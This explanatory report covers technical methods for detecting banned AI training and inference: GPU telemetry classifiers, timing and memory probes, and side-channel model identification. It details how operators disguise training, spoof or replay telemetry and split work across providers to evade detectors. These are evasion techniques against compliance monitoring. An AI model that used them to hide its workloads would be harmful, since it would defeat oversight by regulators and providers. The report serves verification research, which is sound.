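# Detecting banned AI models while they run: cloud telemetry, memory inspection, driver checks and power measurement

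## What a running model leaves to be detected

A finished AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training is the computing that changes the weights, including fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model. Inference is the computing that uses the weights, without changing them, to produce an output such as an answer or an image. Both usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once.

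A government that bans certain models can enforce the ban by searching for their files or by detecting the models while they run, using the traces that computing leaves in memory, power use and network traffic. The verifier, the party that does the checking, may be a cloud company, a regulator or a treaty inspector. Research on this kind of detection is young. Most published tests concern hidden training, and far fewer concern someone secretly running a banned model that has already been trained.

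### One request on a rented GPU

Suppose a customer, or tenant, rents a server from a cloud company and runs a language model on it to answer a question. The tenant controls the software on the rented machine, while the cloud company controls the hardware and the hypervisor, the software layer that runs virtual machines and can inspect them from outside. The driver passes calculations from the tenant's program to the GPU.

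Before a model can answer questions, its weights must be loaded into GPU memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, and Google Cloud's *Accelerate model downloads on GKE with NVIDIA Run:ai Model Streamer* gives 141 GB for one such model, Llama 3.3. An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so the tenant has to spread the model over two or more. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, starts up. The program checks that the GPU has enough free memory, builds the model's structure, copies in the weights, runs a dummy calculation to measure the remaining space, and reserves that space for the intermediate results of each conversation. This appears as a large inbound transfer, followed by GPU memory use that rises and stays high. The final level is a poor guide to the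 model's size, because vLLM fills memory up to a share that the tenant sets, such as 80%, whatever the model.

When a question arrives, vLLM splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the driver launches the work in two phases. During prefill, the GPU processes all the question's tokens together, limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, limited by memory speed because each step reads all the weights from memory again. For a single user, a 300-token answer from a 141 GB model means reading about 42 terabytes. With many users at once, one pass over the weights can produce a token for each of them, but every pass still reads all the weights.

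All this work changes the chip's routine readings, known as telemetry, and collecting them adds almost no overhead. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a detector that uses nine of these readings, sampled once a second: how busy the GPU is, how busy its memory is, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the machine. Their detector looks for hidden training, but inference also changes these nine readings.

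Finally, the machine sends out the generated tokens. An answer of a few hundred words is a few kilobytes of outbound traffic, far less than the transfer that brought the weights in.

The tenant can see every one of these steps in full, but the cloud provider sees much less. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) surveyed what providers collect. Providers hold billing records of which hardware a customer used and for how long, and they already log power consumption and traffic between machines. Some also log how busy each GPU and its memory are. By design, providers typically cannot inspect a customer's code or data.

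A provider sometimes cannot read even the GPU's own measurements. It may assign a whole GPU to one tenant's virtual machine, an arrangement called pass-through. Only the driver inside that virtual machine then has access to the chip, according to NVIDIA's documentation. The company's guide *Monitoring GPU Performance* states that its tools can monitor such a GPU only from inside the tenant's machine, not from the hypervisor. The provider then has to rely on its power, network and billing records, or ask the tenant to run a monitoring program.

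NVIDIA offers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, whose software agent sends power, temperature, utilisation and memory-bandwidth readings to the company's cloud. The service also checks whether the GPU's firmware is genuine, though only on the two newest of the three chip generations it supports. NVIDIA describes the service as opt-in and customer-installed, so someone running a banned model can choose not to install it.

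An outside inspector sees what an agreement provides for. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), lists cameras, resident inspectors, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, and repeat runs of work the operator has declared. Cankaya proposes tapping the network cables in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the same institute.

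| Step | Trace | Cloud provider | Chip maker | Outside inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights move from storage to GPU memory | Large inbound transfer; GPU memory fills | Size of the transfer, normally not its contents | Machine readings, if the customer installs the agent | Network traffic, if taps are in place |
| Driver launches prefill and decode | Utilisation, memory traffic, power, heat | Power and traffic between machines; GPU gauges only where its tools reach the chip | The same gauges, through the agent | Power and heat, from meters on site |
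| Tokens leave | Small outbound transfer | Volume and timing | No text, only machine readings | Network traffic, if taps are in place |

### What a search for files can miss

A file search works badly against anyone who takes simple precautions. Renaming the model's files defeats a search by name. Cloud customers can also keep their data encrypted in storage and in transit, as Heim and colleagues note, and the provider cannot tell an encrypted model from any other encrypted archive.

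The weights may also never be stored on the disk of the machine that runs them. Usually, the server downloads the model to its local disk and then copies it to the GPU. Microsoft's *Eliminate LLM Cold starts* (2026) describes a tool that skips the disk and streams the weights from remote storage through ordinary memory into GPU memory. On a server with eight H100s, a model of 233 gibibytes (about 250 GB) loaded in 37 seconds, compared with nearly four minutes by the usual route. Microsoft promotes the tool as a way to save money on idle GPUs, not to conceal models, but an inspector who searched that server's disk would find at most some small configuration files. The full copy is in a storage account that could belong to another company or be in another country.

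However the weights reach the machine, the GPU cannot produce a token unless they are in its memory in usable form and it does the arithmetic. This is the reason to examine computation as well as files. Confidential computing limits this approach because the hardware encrypts a workload's memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, but the workload still draws power and produces heat.

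### What existing proposals ask a verifier to find

"Banned model" can mean several things, and the signal that a verifier needs changes with the meaning.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. It requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be kept in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lowest of these thresholds and two years to reach the highest, so small unmonitored clusters are of little use to a violator. Inference on existing models stays legal, partly because developers have published the weights of many of the 50 to 100 models already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the draft calls it "not feasible" to stop people using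 them.

The other reason is a judgement about danger that is now dated. As of August 2025, the draft says, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. The draft acknowledges that governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means, once a model exists that could cause catastrophe through inference or substantially automate AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concentrates on large training runs, although it expects substantial danger from inference and further training on models that already exist.

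A size or training threshold can also apply to running a model. Aguirre (2023) proposes such a ban in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay since revised. Its *Appendixes* set out risk tiers, and the top tier prohibits both training and deploying any model that took more than 10^27 FLOP to train. This is much harder to check at run time than a ban on training, because a model's inference doesn't show how much computing was used to train it. Size isn't a reliable guide either, because Aguirre counts the training of a large "teacher" model towards the total of any smaller model distilled from it, so a small model can exceed the limit. The verifier has to identify the running model and then consult a record of its training history.

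Rules about particular models also need that identification. Cankaya's sample rules for an agreement between rival states include a whitelist, under which no AI system may run, even inside the company that built it, until it is approved, for instance by passing a standard set of tests. A whitelist also bars slightly altered copies of banned models, which a blacklist would miss. Heim and colleagues considered having cloud providers refuse to run unlicensed models, but judged in 2024 that providers could not do this without looking directly at customers' code or data.

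Other rules restrict what people do with a model, not the model itself. Cankaya lists covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping users without clearance with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Another of the sample rules would deny tool use to frontier systems whose reasoning humans cannot read. Aguirre treats autonomy as a property of the system, which counts as strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. A strongly autonomous system that also has great generality and expert-level ability would need a safety case before deployment, but would not be banned outright. Testers can assess autonomy in this sense before release, but determining whether a particular copy is operating autonomously at a given time requires examining its inputs, its outputs and the tools it calls.

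The last type of rule caps the rate of inference. Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes a hard limit of 10^20 FLOP per second, to stop an AI system from thinking too fast or on too large a scale. The appendixes define the rate as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For a single model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the whole cluster it runs on. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit format, so the cap corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at full speed, or more at the lower speeds they reach in practice. Reporting would be required starting at a hundredth of the cap.

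This may be the easiest of the rules to check for chips in known facilities. Heim and colleagues show how a provider can put an upper bound on how much computing a customer does from billing data alone, by multiplying the hardware's rated speed by the hours billed and an assumed utilisation. Tenants can hardly falsify those records. But Aguirre's cap applies to a system of connected models and software, so the verifier also has to learn which chips work together. A hundred thousand GPUs that serve unrelated customers may contain no such system.

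### Four questions, from easier to harder

Behind these rules lie four questions that a detector might answer about a workload, the computing job on a chip or group of chips.

Scientific simulation and graphics use the same chips as AI, but Heim and colleagues expect providers to be able to tell AI from these other workloads by their outward features.

*Is it training or inference?* Large training runs keep thousands of chips almost constantly busy, with regular patterns of traffic among them, and exchange little data with the outside world. Inference answers requests as they arrive. Inference uses only a forward pass, while training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust each weight. Rahman and Tajdari put the backward pass at about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. Training also needs much faster links between chips, so Scher and colleagues suggest that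 slow cabling could confine a cluster to inference.

Identifying which model is running is harder because the physical differences are smaller. A model and its fine-tuned variant have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, and they perform the same sequence of operations on slightly different numbers. Power and utilisation measurements are therefore almost useless for telling them apart.

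The text distinguishes one use of a model from another, since the same weights on the same chip can draft a legitimate email or a fraudulent one. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard it would be to monitor inference for dangerous uses. Cankaya considers an approved model doing a forbidden task the most challenging violation, and reasons that a system able to catch it would also catch unapproved models and covert training.

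Enforcing a ban on large training runs therefore requires answering the second question and counting operations. Enforcing the rate cap requires the same count and a map of connected chips. Bans on named models, and on running models whose training exceeded a threshold, depend on answering the third question, and rules on use depend on answering the fourth. The best-developed methods, which read telemetry, try to answer the first two.

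### Tenant and operator

A detector's value depends on who is trying to fool it. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two adversaries. One is a tenant who rents GPUs and controls the software that runs on them, but not the host system, the hypervisor or the hardware. The tenant might disguise a workload, or split it among several cloud companies so that none of them sees enough to report. In this case the verifier is the cloud provider, which has its own meters and can cut the tenant off. Pass-through weakens the provider's position because any reading taken inside the virtual machine passes through software that the tenant controls.

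The operator owns or runs the hardware and controls all the software on it. The verifier is an outside regulator or foreign inspectorate, and it gets all its software readings from the operator it suspects. Rahman and Tajdari's results apply here only if the chips themselves prevent the operator from switching off, altering or faking the telemetry. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government colludes with all its domestic companies, and therefore trusts no chip that the other side made.

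Rahman and Tajdari argue that neither adversary can train without using the energy that the backward pass requires. This helps enforce a ban on training, but it doesn't help catch someone who runs a forbidden model and declares a permitted one of similar size. Both workloads are inference, so the violator has no extra energy use to hide.

Cankaya is somewhat reassured by the violator's need for secrecy. A state that wants to break an agreement while remaining a party to it has to avoid discovery every time, and cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A detector that misses most violations can therefore still deter an operator with a lot to lose, but it will be less of a deterrent to a tenant who can open a new account under another name.

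## Classifying cloud workloads from GPU telemetry

Cloud companies already hold much of the data needed to detect banned workloads. Heim and colleagues conducted six interviews with commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024, and compared types of data by how easily a customer could falsify them. Names, billing addresses and internet addresses are easy to fake, while billing records are nearly impossible to alter. A customer can change the power draw, network traffic or apparent chip activity only by changing the workload itself, which probably makes it slower.

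Heim and colleagues give cloud providers four roles in regulation. As a securer, a provider protects its customers' weights and data from theft. As a record keeper, it logs who used how much computing, so that a regulator can trace an incident. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether their workloads match what they have declared. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off the computing of customers who break the rules. Providers are well equipped for enforcement because they control the machines. Verification is harder because the provider has to find out which accounts to act against.

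Cloud providers hardly need a detector to notice the largest training runs. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) estimated that a run above 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in a since-rescinded US executive order, would occupy at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days, and that renting them would cost at least $350 million. Fewer than a dozen organisations trained at that scale, and a customer would have to negotiate for the chips in advance. Network traffic could then help confirm that the chips were training a model and not serving users, since a large inference service sends tokens to many internet addresses and often has less traffic at night.

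Bans such as the one in the draft treaty cover much smaller runs. At the same rental price, a run at the treaty's training limit of 10^24 FLOP costs about $3.5 million, and one at 10^22 FLOP, where its monitoring begins, costs about $35,000. Many legitimate customers spend that much, so the provider has to look more closely at the chips to find hidden training among them.

### How one detector works

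Rahman and Tajdari built their detector for this purpose. It uses nine readings available on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016. Collecting them adds almost no overhead, whereas a profiling tool that records the chip's internal operations in more detail can make the same work take 13 to 54 times as long.

The readings differ between training and inference mainly because training includes a backward pass, which goes through the model's layers in reverse. For each layer, the chip calculates how changes in the layer's weights and in its inputs would affect the error. It needs the result for the inputs to do the same calculations for the preceding layer. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about twice as much, and training takes about three times as much as inference on the same text.

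After the backward pass, the training program updates the weights. The update requires little arithmetic but many memory reads and writes, so power draw dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this update makes training stand out most in direct measurements of a chip's electric current.

Heavy arithmetic alone doesn't identify training, because an inference server with plenty of requests can work its chip as hard as a training job does. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training workload configurations on an H100. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range they had measured for training. The prefill phase of inference, which processes a whole prompt at once, came closest to training. The detector therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time.

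The software divides the readings into windows. For the main results, each window lasts 30 seconds and a new one begins every 15 seconds. The software then reduces each window to 166 numbers, called features. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics, such as the average, the spread and the highest value, with 13 for each type of reading. Others record whether power, utilisation and memory use repeat after a few seconds, whether power fluctuates at a regular frequency, whether memory use climbs or levels off, and how much of the time the chip is idle.

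A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether average power exceeds a certain value. The trees are each trained on a different random sample of labelled examples, and their combined output is a probability that the window shows training. Rahman and Tajdari compared this method with three others. Another tree-based method did almost as well, and the simplest, which only adds up weighted features, reached about 90% accuracy.

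The version of the classifier meant for practical use has two stages. The first uses all the features to separate AI from other work. The second separates training from inference using only the rhythms and shapes of the signals, ignoring the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. Holding a chip at the power level typical of inference therefore does little to disguise training.

Rahman and Tajdari's results all concern hidden training. The detector doesn't distinguish between kinds of inference, so it can't identify a banned model that is already trained.

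### Tests on open and disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip with 192 GB of memory. Of these, 867 were training runs (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. For the main results, the detector classified only runs it had not learned from, though it could have learned from similar ones.

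The classifier labeled 98.2% of the 30-second windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of training windows (the detection rate) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other windows (the false-positive rate). Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed its accuracy.

The detector also worked on GPU types missing from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari left out each type in turn and then tested the detector on it. On undisguised work, accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine types and at least 99.4% for the B200. A provider could therefore keep using a detector as it buys new chips, provided the detector was trained on a good mix of older ones. Detectors trained on a single type of consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

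Workloads in real clouds will probably be harder to classify. All the tests ran on single machines with at most eight GPUs, and the largest model Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion weights. Their examples of permitted work don't include inference servers that handle many users at once, a common use of rented GPUs. If such servers often resemble training, the false-positive rate in practice will be higher than 3%.

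In 2024, Heim and colleagues raised a similar objection to earlier classifiers. The researchers who built those classifiers had mostly run the workloads themselves, with more uniform software and fewer hardware configurations than real customers use. Training methods also change, so a provider would have to keep updating the examples its classifier learns from.

In the more original part of their study, Rahman and Tajdari tested the detector against disguised training over five rounds. In each round they devised new disguises, tried them on the existing detector and then retrained it. By the end they had 20 families of disguise. Once the detector had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. In a harder test, they withheld one family from the examples and measured how often the retrained detector still caught it.

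| Round | General type of disguise | Detection before retraining | Detection after retraining, with that disguise withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spreading disguised training over several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
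| 5 | Disguises designed with knowledge of the detector | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Excluding the fifth round, the detector caught an average of 95.2% of training under an unfamiliar disguise, but detection fell below 90% for five of the 20 families. Rahman and Tajdari wrote all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard programming framework, and did not test an adversary who rewrites the low-level programs that run on the GPU.

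The result from using several GPUs together is the most encouraging for a ban on large training runs, which need many chips. These chips must keep exchanging data, which leaves patterns that are hard to hide on all of them at once. It is still unknown whether detection stays above 99% across thousands of chips, but Rahman and Tajdari expect large-scale training to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication.

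Detection was weakest in the fifth round. The 87% figure is for disguised fine-tuning of a whole model, and the 43% figure is for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and leaves a much fainter trace because it trains only a small set of added weights. Rahman and Tajdari compare this round to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the detector. That comparison makes the threat sound more remote than it is, because they have also released a detector to the public. Adversaries could study the detector of any provider that used the public version unchanged, so a provider would do better to retrain it and keep the new version secret.

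Even a 43% detection rate per window may be enough if the verifier watches for long enough. An hour contains 120 separate half-minute windows. At the reported rates, a verifier could expect about 51 flags from the disguised LoRA training and about four from an ordinary job. This assumes every job behaves like the average, but the 43% is an average over three variants of the disguise. A variant that the detector almost never flags would stay hidden however long it ran.

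To disguise a training run, an evader has to spread the extra arithmetic of training over more time or more chips, or train less. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this makes evasion uneconomic for the largest models, but they leave the cost of evasion in the fifth round to future work. The extra cost is a much weaker deterrent to light fine-tuning, which needs little computing to begin with. Telemetry is therefore better suited to enforcing a ban on large training runs than a ban on modifying existing models.

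### From an alarm to a decision

A provider that ran this detector on all its customers would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it handles a million jobs, of which 1,000 are prohibited training, and the reported rates apply to each job. The detector catches 98.9% of the prohibited jobs, or 989. It also flags 3.06% of the 999,000 permitted jobs, or about 30,600, so only about 3% of its alarms are correct.

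In Rahman and Tajdari's test, by contrast, 97% of the windows the detector flagged were training. The error rates are the same in both cases, but training made up about half of the test data, whereas only one job in a thousand in the example is prohibited training.

The example also favors the detector, because the published rates are for 30-second windows, not whole jobs. A permitted one-hour job spans 120 windows. If errors were independent, it would have a 98% chance of at least one false flag, so a provider can't treat a single flag as an alarm. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) raises an alarm only when a detector flags three of five successive windows.

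If errors were independent, that rule would reduce the chance of a false alarm in any given set of five windows to about 0.03% and still catch nearly all undisguised training. But real errors are unlikely to be independent. A legitimate but unusual program that looks like training in one window will probably look like training in the next, so waiting for more flags doesn't correct that kind of mistake.

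The provider can improve the odds in several ways. The table applies three of them to the million-job example.

| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 989 | 30,600 | 3% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1%, detection rate unchanged | 989 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Second check with the same error rates but independent errors | 978 | 935 | 51% |
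| Provider examines only the 10,000 largest jobs, which include all the prohibited ones | 989 | 275 | 78% |

The first change comes from adjusting the probability at which the detector raises an alarm, which its operator can do without retraining it. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training at one facility to set this threshold low and accept false alarms, and a cloud provider to set it high to spare legitimate customers. The table is optimistic here, because raising the threshold normally makes the detector miss more training too.

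Examining fewer jobs helps most in this example. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list the hardware configurations that can train a frontier model efficiently, then examine only the customers who rent them. This works well for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but much less well for 10^22, where the provider would still have to examine many ordinary businesses.

A tenant can also try to stay below the filter by dividing the work among several providers. Heim and Egan propose that providers compare their lists of customers near the threshold using private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the customers they have in common. The tenant could use a different identity with each provider, so this comparison depends on reliable identity checks.

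A second check is useful only if it uses new evidence, because another classifier using the same nine readings would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Heim and colleagues outline a process in which the customer declares what the hardware is for. The provider then tests the declaration with an automated classifier and investigates further if the result is uncertain. For example, it can look at network traffic or ask the customer for an explanation, as banks do with suspicious payments. Spending an hour on each of the 31,600 alarms in the original example would take about 16 people a year, which is another reason to filter them first.

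The provider's response should depend on how strong the evidence is. A 3% chance that a customer is breaking the rules may justify an automated request for information, but it doesn't justify cutting the customer off. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, given the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They describe milder measures, such as slowing or limiting a workload until the customer has the right approvals, and they want any licensing scheme to include an appeals process.

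### When the readings may be false

Everything above assumes that the readings are genuine, but software on the host machine collects them from the GPU and passes them on. Whoever controls that software can invent readings, or record them during permitted work and replay them while the chip does something else. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier can detect this, because its input would be a convincing record of a job the chip isn't running.

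An operator always has this option, and a tenant has it under pass-through. Rahman and Tajdari's results for tenants therefore hold only where the provider can collect the readings itself or otherwise be sure that nobody has altered them.

The provider may also have reasons to ignore violations. Some AI companies own their data centres, and others have close financial ties to a cloud provider. Heim and colleagues think the incentives for false reporting are unusually strong in these cases, because both sides gain from fast AI development. They recommend extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for providers. These measures would treat the provider more as an operator under inspection than as an independent verifier.

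Measuring power separately from the GPU's own readings can expose some false readings. Rahman and Tajdari used a household smart plug to record a desktop computer's power use during 49 workloads. The plug's measurements broadly followed the GPU's reported power draw. Four of the disguises also made the computer's main processor work much harder, and power use outside the GPU rose to between 180 and 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. The plug measured this extra power, which the GPU's readings don't include. In a data centre, the verifier would need either meters outside the operator's control or chips with tamper-resistant counters.

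Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, consider what a verifier can learn when it trusts neither the host machine nor the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle containing fresh random numbers, checks the answer and measures how long it took to arrive, which is longer if the chip is busy with other work. The method doesn't use the chip's counters.

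They designed four such probes, each loading a different part of the chip. One searches for a number that meets a mathematical condition, which takes many parallel attempts and a lot of memory. Another runs a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, so its normal duration is easy to predict. A third multiplies large matrices, competing directly with AI workloads for the circuits that do most of their arithmetic.

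The fourth probe tests memory. The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data and, at an unpredictable moment, requests a calculation that uses all of that data. If the operator has moved it elsewhere to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch the data over a slower connection.

Monfared and colleagues tested the probes on two NVIDIA chips, the older T4 and the H100, while language models ran on them. On the T4, the search puzzle took longer when a model with 1.1 billion weights was running, and longer still with one of 7 billion. The matrix puzzle showed a similar pattern on the H100. For the memory test, they placed 60 GB of random data on the H100. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's ordinary memory instead. A model with 72 billion weights didn't fit beside the data, and the resulting delay revealed that the model was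 running.

These models were doing inference, so the probes respond to inference as well as hidden training. But a late answer shows only that the chip is busy or that something else is using its memory. It doesn't show whether the other work is training or inference, or which model is running. The probes are therefore most useful where the rules require a chip to be idle. The memory test could also help enforce a ban on running large models, since a GPU mostly filled with the verifier's random data has little room for model weights.

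The first three probes run continuously, so they use extra power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test uses almost no extra power, but it takes up most of the chip's memory, so it is impractical on a GPU serving a large permitted model.

Monfared and colleagues have not yet set thresholds for what counts as a late answer, or measured detection and false-positive rates. They also considered whether a different machine might answer in place of the GPU under test. Different GPU types round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier can tell which type did the calculation. It can't tell two chips of the same type apart, which is a serious gap in a data centre with thousands of identical GPUs.

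## Identifying which model is running, and for what

Telemetry detectors that separate training from inference can't enforce a ban on running a particular model, because a banned model and a permitted one both do inference. The verifier has to find differences in how the two models compute.

Running a model involves a long sequence of calculations, mostly multiplications of large grids of numbers called matrices. Anthropic, in a paper on confidential inference, describes the order and layout of these operations as essentially the model's architecture. An observer who can measure the size and order of the calculations can therefore work out a good deal of the architecture without reading any weights, though that may not be enough to identify the model.

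### How a model's shape sets its calculations

A language model is a stack of layers that every token passes through in order. In each layer, a part called attention draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. The model's width is how many numbers represent a token between layers. In the classic design, a layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² weights, a third in attention and the rest in the feed-forward block. A model with 80 layers of width 8,192 and one with 20 layers of width 16,384 therefore both have about 64 billion weights in their layers, but the GPU runs the second in fewer, larger steps.

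A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward blocks into many "experts" and sends each token to a few of them, so it uses only part of its weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token. It takes up far more memory than a dense model with 70 billion weights, which uses all of them for every token, but it does less arithmetic per token. Precision, the number of bits that store each weight, also affects how much data the GPU has to move.

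Together these choices limit how fast a model can run. If a dense model has 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, the GPU has to read about 70 GB from memory to produce each token for a single user. NVIDIA's H200 can read at most 4,800 GB per second, so it can produce at most about 69 tokens per second (4,800 ÷ 70).

A verifier can also use this arithmetic in reverse, to work out from a chip's speed the most data it could be reading per token. An H200 producing 60 tokens per second for one user can't be reading more than 80 GB per token. That rules out the same model at 16 bits, which would need 140 GB. It doesn't rule out other models of the same shape and precision, or a model half the size at 16 bits. The limit also fails if the operator uses speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in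 one pass.

Only fast measurements can reveal more than the total. At 69 tokens per second, a model with 80 layers completes about 5,500 layers every second. A telemetry reading taken once a second averages over all of them, so it can't distinguish 80 narrow layers from 20 wide ones.

### What researchers have measured

Most of the evidence comes from computer security research on whether a spy could learn the design of a company's secret model. A verifier could in principle use the same signals. Unlike the telemetry results, nearly all of these studies concern inference.

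*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) was meant for oversight from the start. It used a profiling tool to read a GPU's hardware counters, which record, for example, how much arithmetic each small GPU program does and how many bytes it loads. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave identified families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy using 24 counters, but with an overhead of 1,200–5,300%.

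No commercial service could run like that all the time. *StriaTrace* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes production language-model services as bound by strict speed targets. A verifier could take short samples instead. The paper's test code, on GitHub as sept-usc's *Wave*, generates only two tokens per measurement. But sampling works only if the operator can't switch to a permitted model whenever a sample begins.

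Wave's code also checks claims about a model's size. Given a claimed minimum or maximum, a solver searches for a model that would break the limit and still fit the counter readings. If it finds one, the claim fails. This could help enforce a cap on the size of running models. The tests set the claimed limit a quarter above or below the true size, and they include an operator who breaks up large calculations to make a model appear smaller. However, they cover only 13 such cases, in layers of width 1,024, far narrower than those of a large model.

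Two other studies used a spy program that shares a GPU with its target. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) used NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a GPU with an ordinary processor. The chip moves data from the processor's memory to the GPU's when the GPU uses it often. A single driver handles these moves for every tenant, so the spy can time its own moves and detect when another tenant's work delays them. This works even across the partitions NVIDIA provides to isolate tenants. *TEXAS* (Motta, 2026), a master's thesis, measured delays in two other parts of the chip that the spy and its target share.

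In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues needed only power and temperature readings, which an ordinary user can request from NVIDIA's own tools. They took about seven readings a second, recorded each model for two minutes at a time, and let the GPU cool to 28°C before every recording.

Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, instead used an antenna to record the weak radio waves that parts of a GPU constantly emit. The strength of these waves changes as the chip reads and writes memory. The researchers recorded them from up to several metres away, in some tests through a wall.

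| Study | Candidates | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Families of inference workloads | Detailed counters on the GPU | 87–93% accuracy |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | 20 language models with up to 3 billion weights | Spy program on the same GPU | Up to 94% on one machine, 72% at a different cloud provider |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | 8 language models from 4 families | Power and temperature of one data-centre GPU | 89% for the family |
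| Chaudhuri and colleagues | 8 vision models from 4 families | Same | 85% for the family |
| Motta | 30 models, including 4 families of transformer | Spy program on a consumer GPU | 0.89 for the transformer family, 0.74–0.82 for models within one |
| Xiao and colleagues | Architectures absent from the training data | Antenna near five types of consumer GPU | 97.6% for layers, 94.0% for their dimensions |

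Motta's figures are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and reflect both missed and mistaken identifications. The accuracies also aren't directly comparable, because some tasks are much easier than others. A random guess would be right 5% of the time among 20 models and 25% among four families.

These studies show that architecture leaks through many channels, but their test conditions were very different from those a verifier would face. The language models were small, and each ran on a single GPU. Xiao and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model, but for Llama they show only an example of the signal. They expect large models spread over several GPUs to be harder to identify, because each chip emits a different signal, and suggest using several antennas. Apart from Wave's tests of broken-up calculations, the studies did not disguise their targets.

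The two methods that use spy programs are also limited because they work on shared GPUs, and someone running a large model usually rents whole ones. Under pass-through, the provider would also need the tenant's cooperation to run a program on the chip.

The 72% result is the only one here that comes from testing a classifier at a different cloud provider. Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained it on recordings from one provider and tested it at another, which used the same type of chip with different versions of NVIDIA's software. For this test they relied mainly on the burst of activity when a model loads. A verifier using the same features would have to be watching when the model started, and could miss one that was already running.

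NVIDIA responded to Energon by telling Chaudhuri and colleagues that users should disable telemetry in security-sensitive settings, including confidential computing and GPUs divided among tenants. Disabling it protects a tenant's secrets from other tenants, but may also remove readings that a verifier would want.

### From a shape to a name

Even if a detector recovered the architecture perfectly, the verifier wouldn't know which model was running. A fine-tuned copy has the same architecture as the original, and a developer can train a new model from scratch in a published architecture.

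A government might want to ban only one of two models that have the same architecture. For example, DeepSeek trained R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, so the two share an architecture. Architecture also doesn't distinguish a permitted model from a copy that someone has fine-tuned to remove its safeguards.

The published averages can hide this problem. The 20 models in PAGE404 include Qwen3-0.6B and Luth-0.6B-Instruct, a version of it fine-tuned for French. A classifier that always identified the other 18 correctly but guessed at random between these two would score 95%. Nazaraliyev and colleagues' best result was slightly lower, so it doesn't show that the method can tell a model from its fine-tuned copy.

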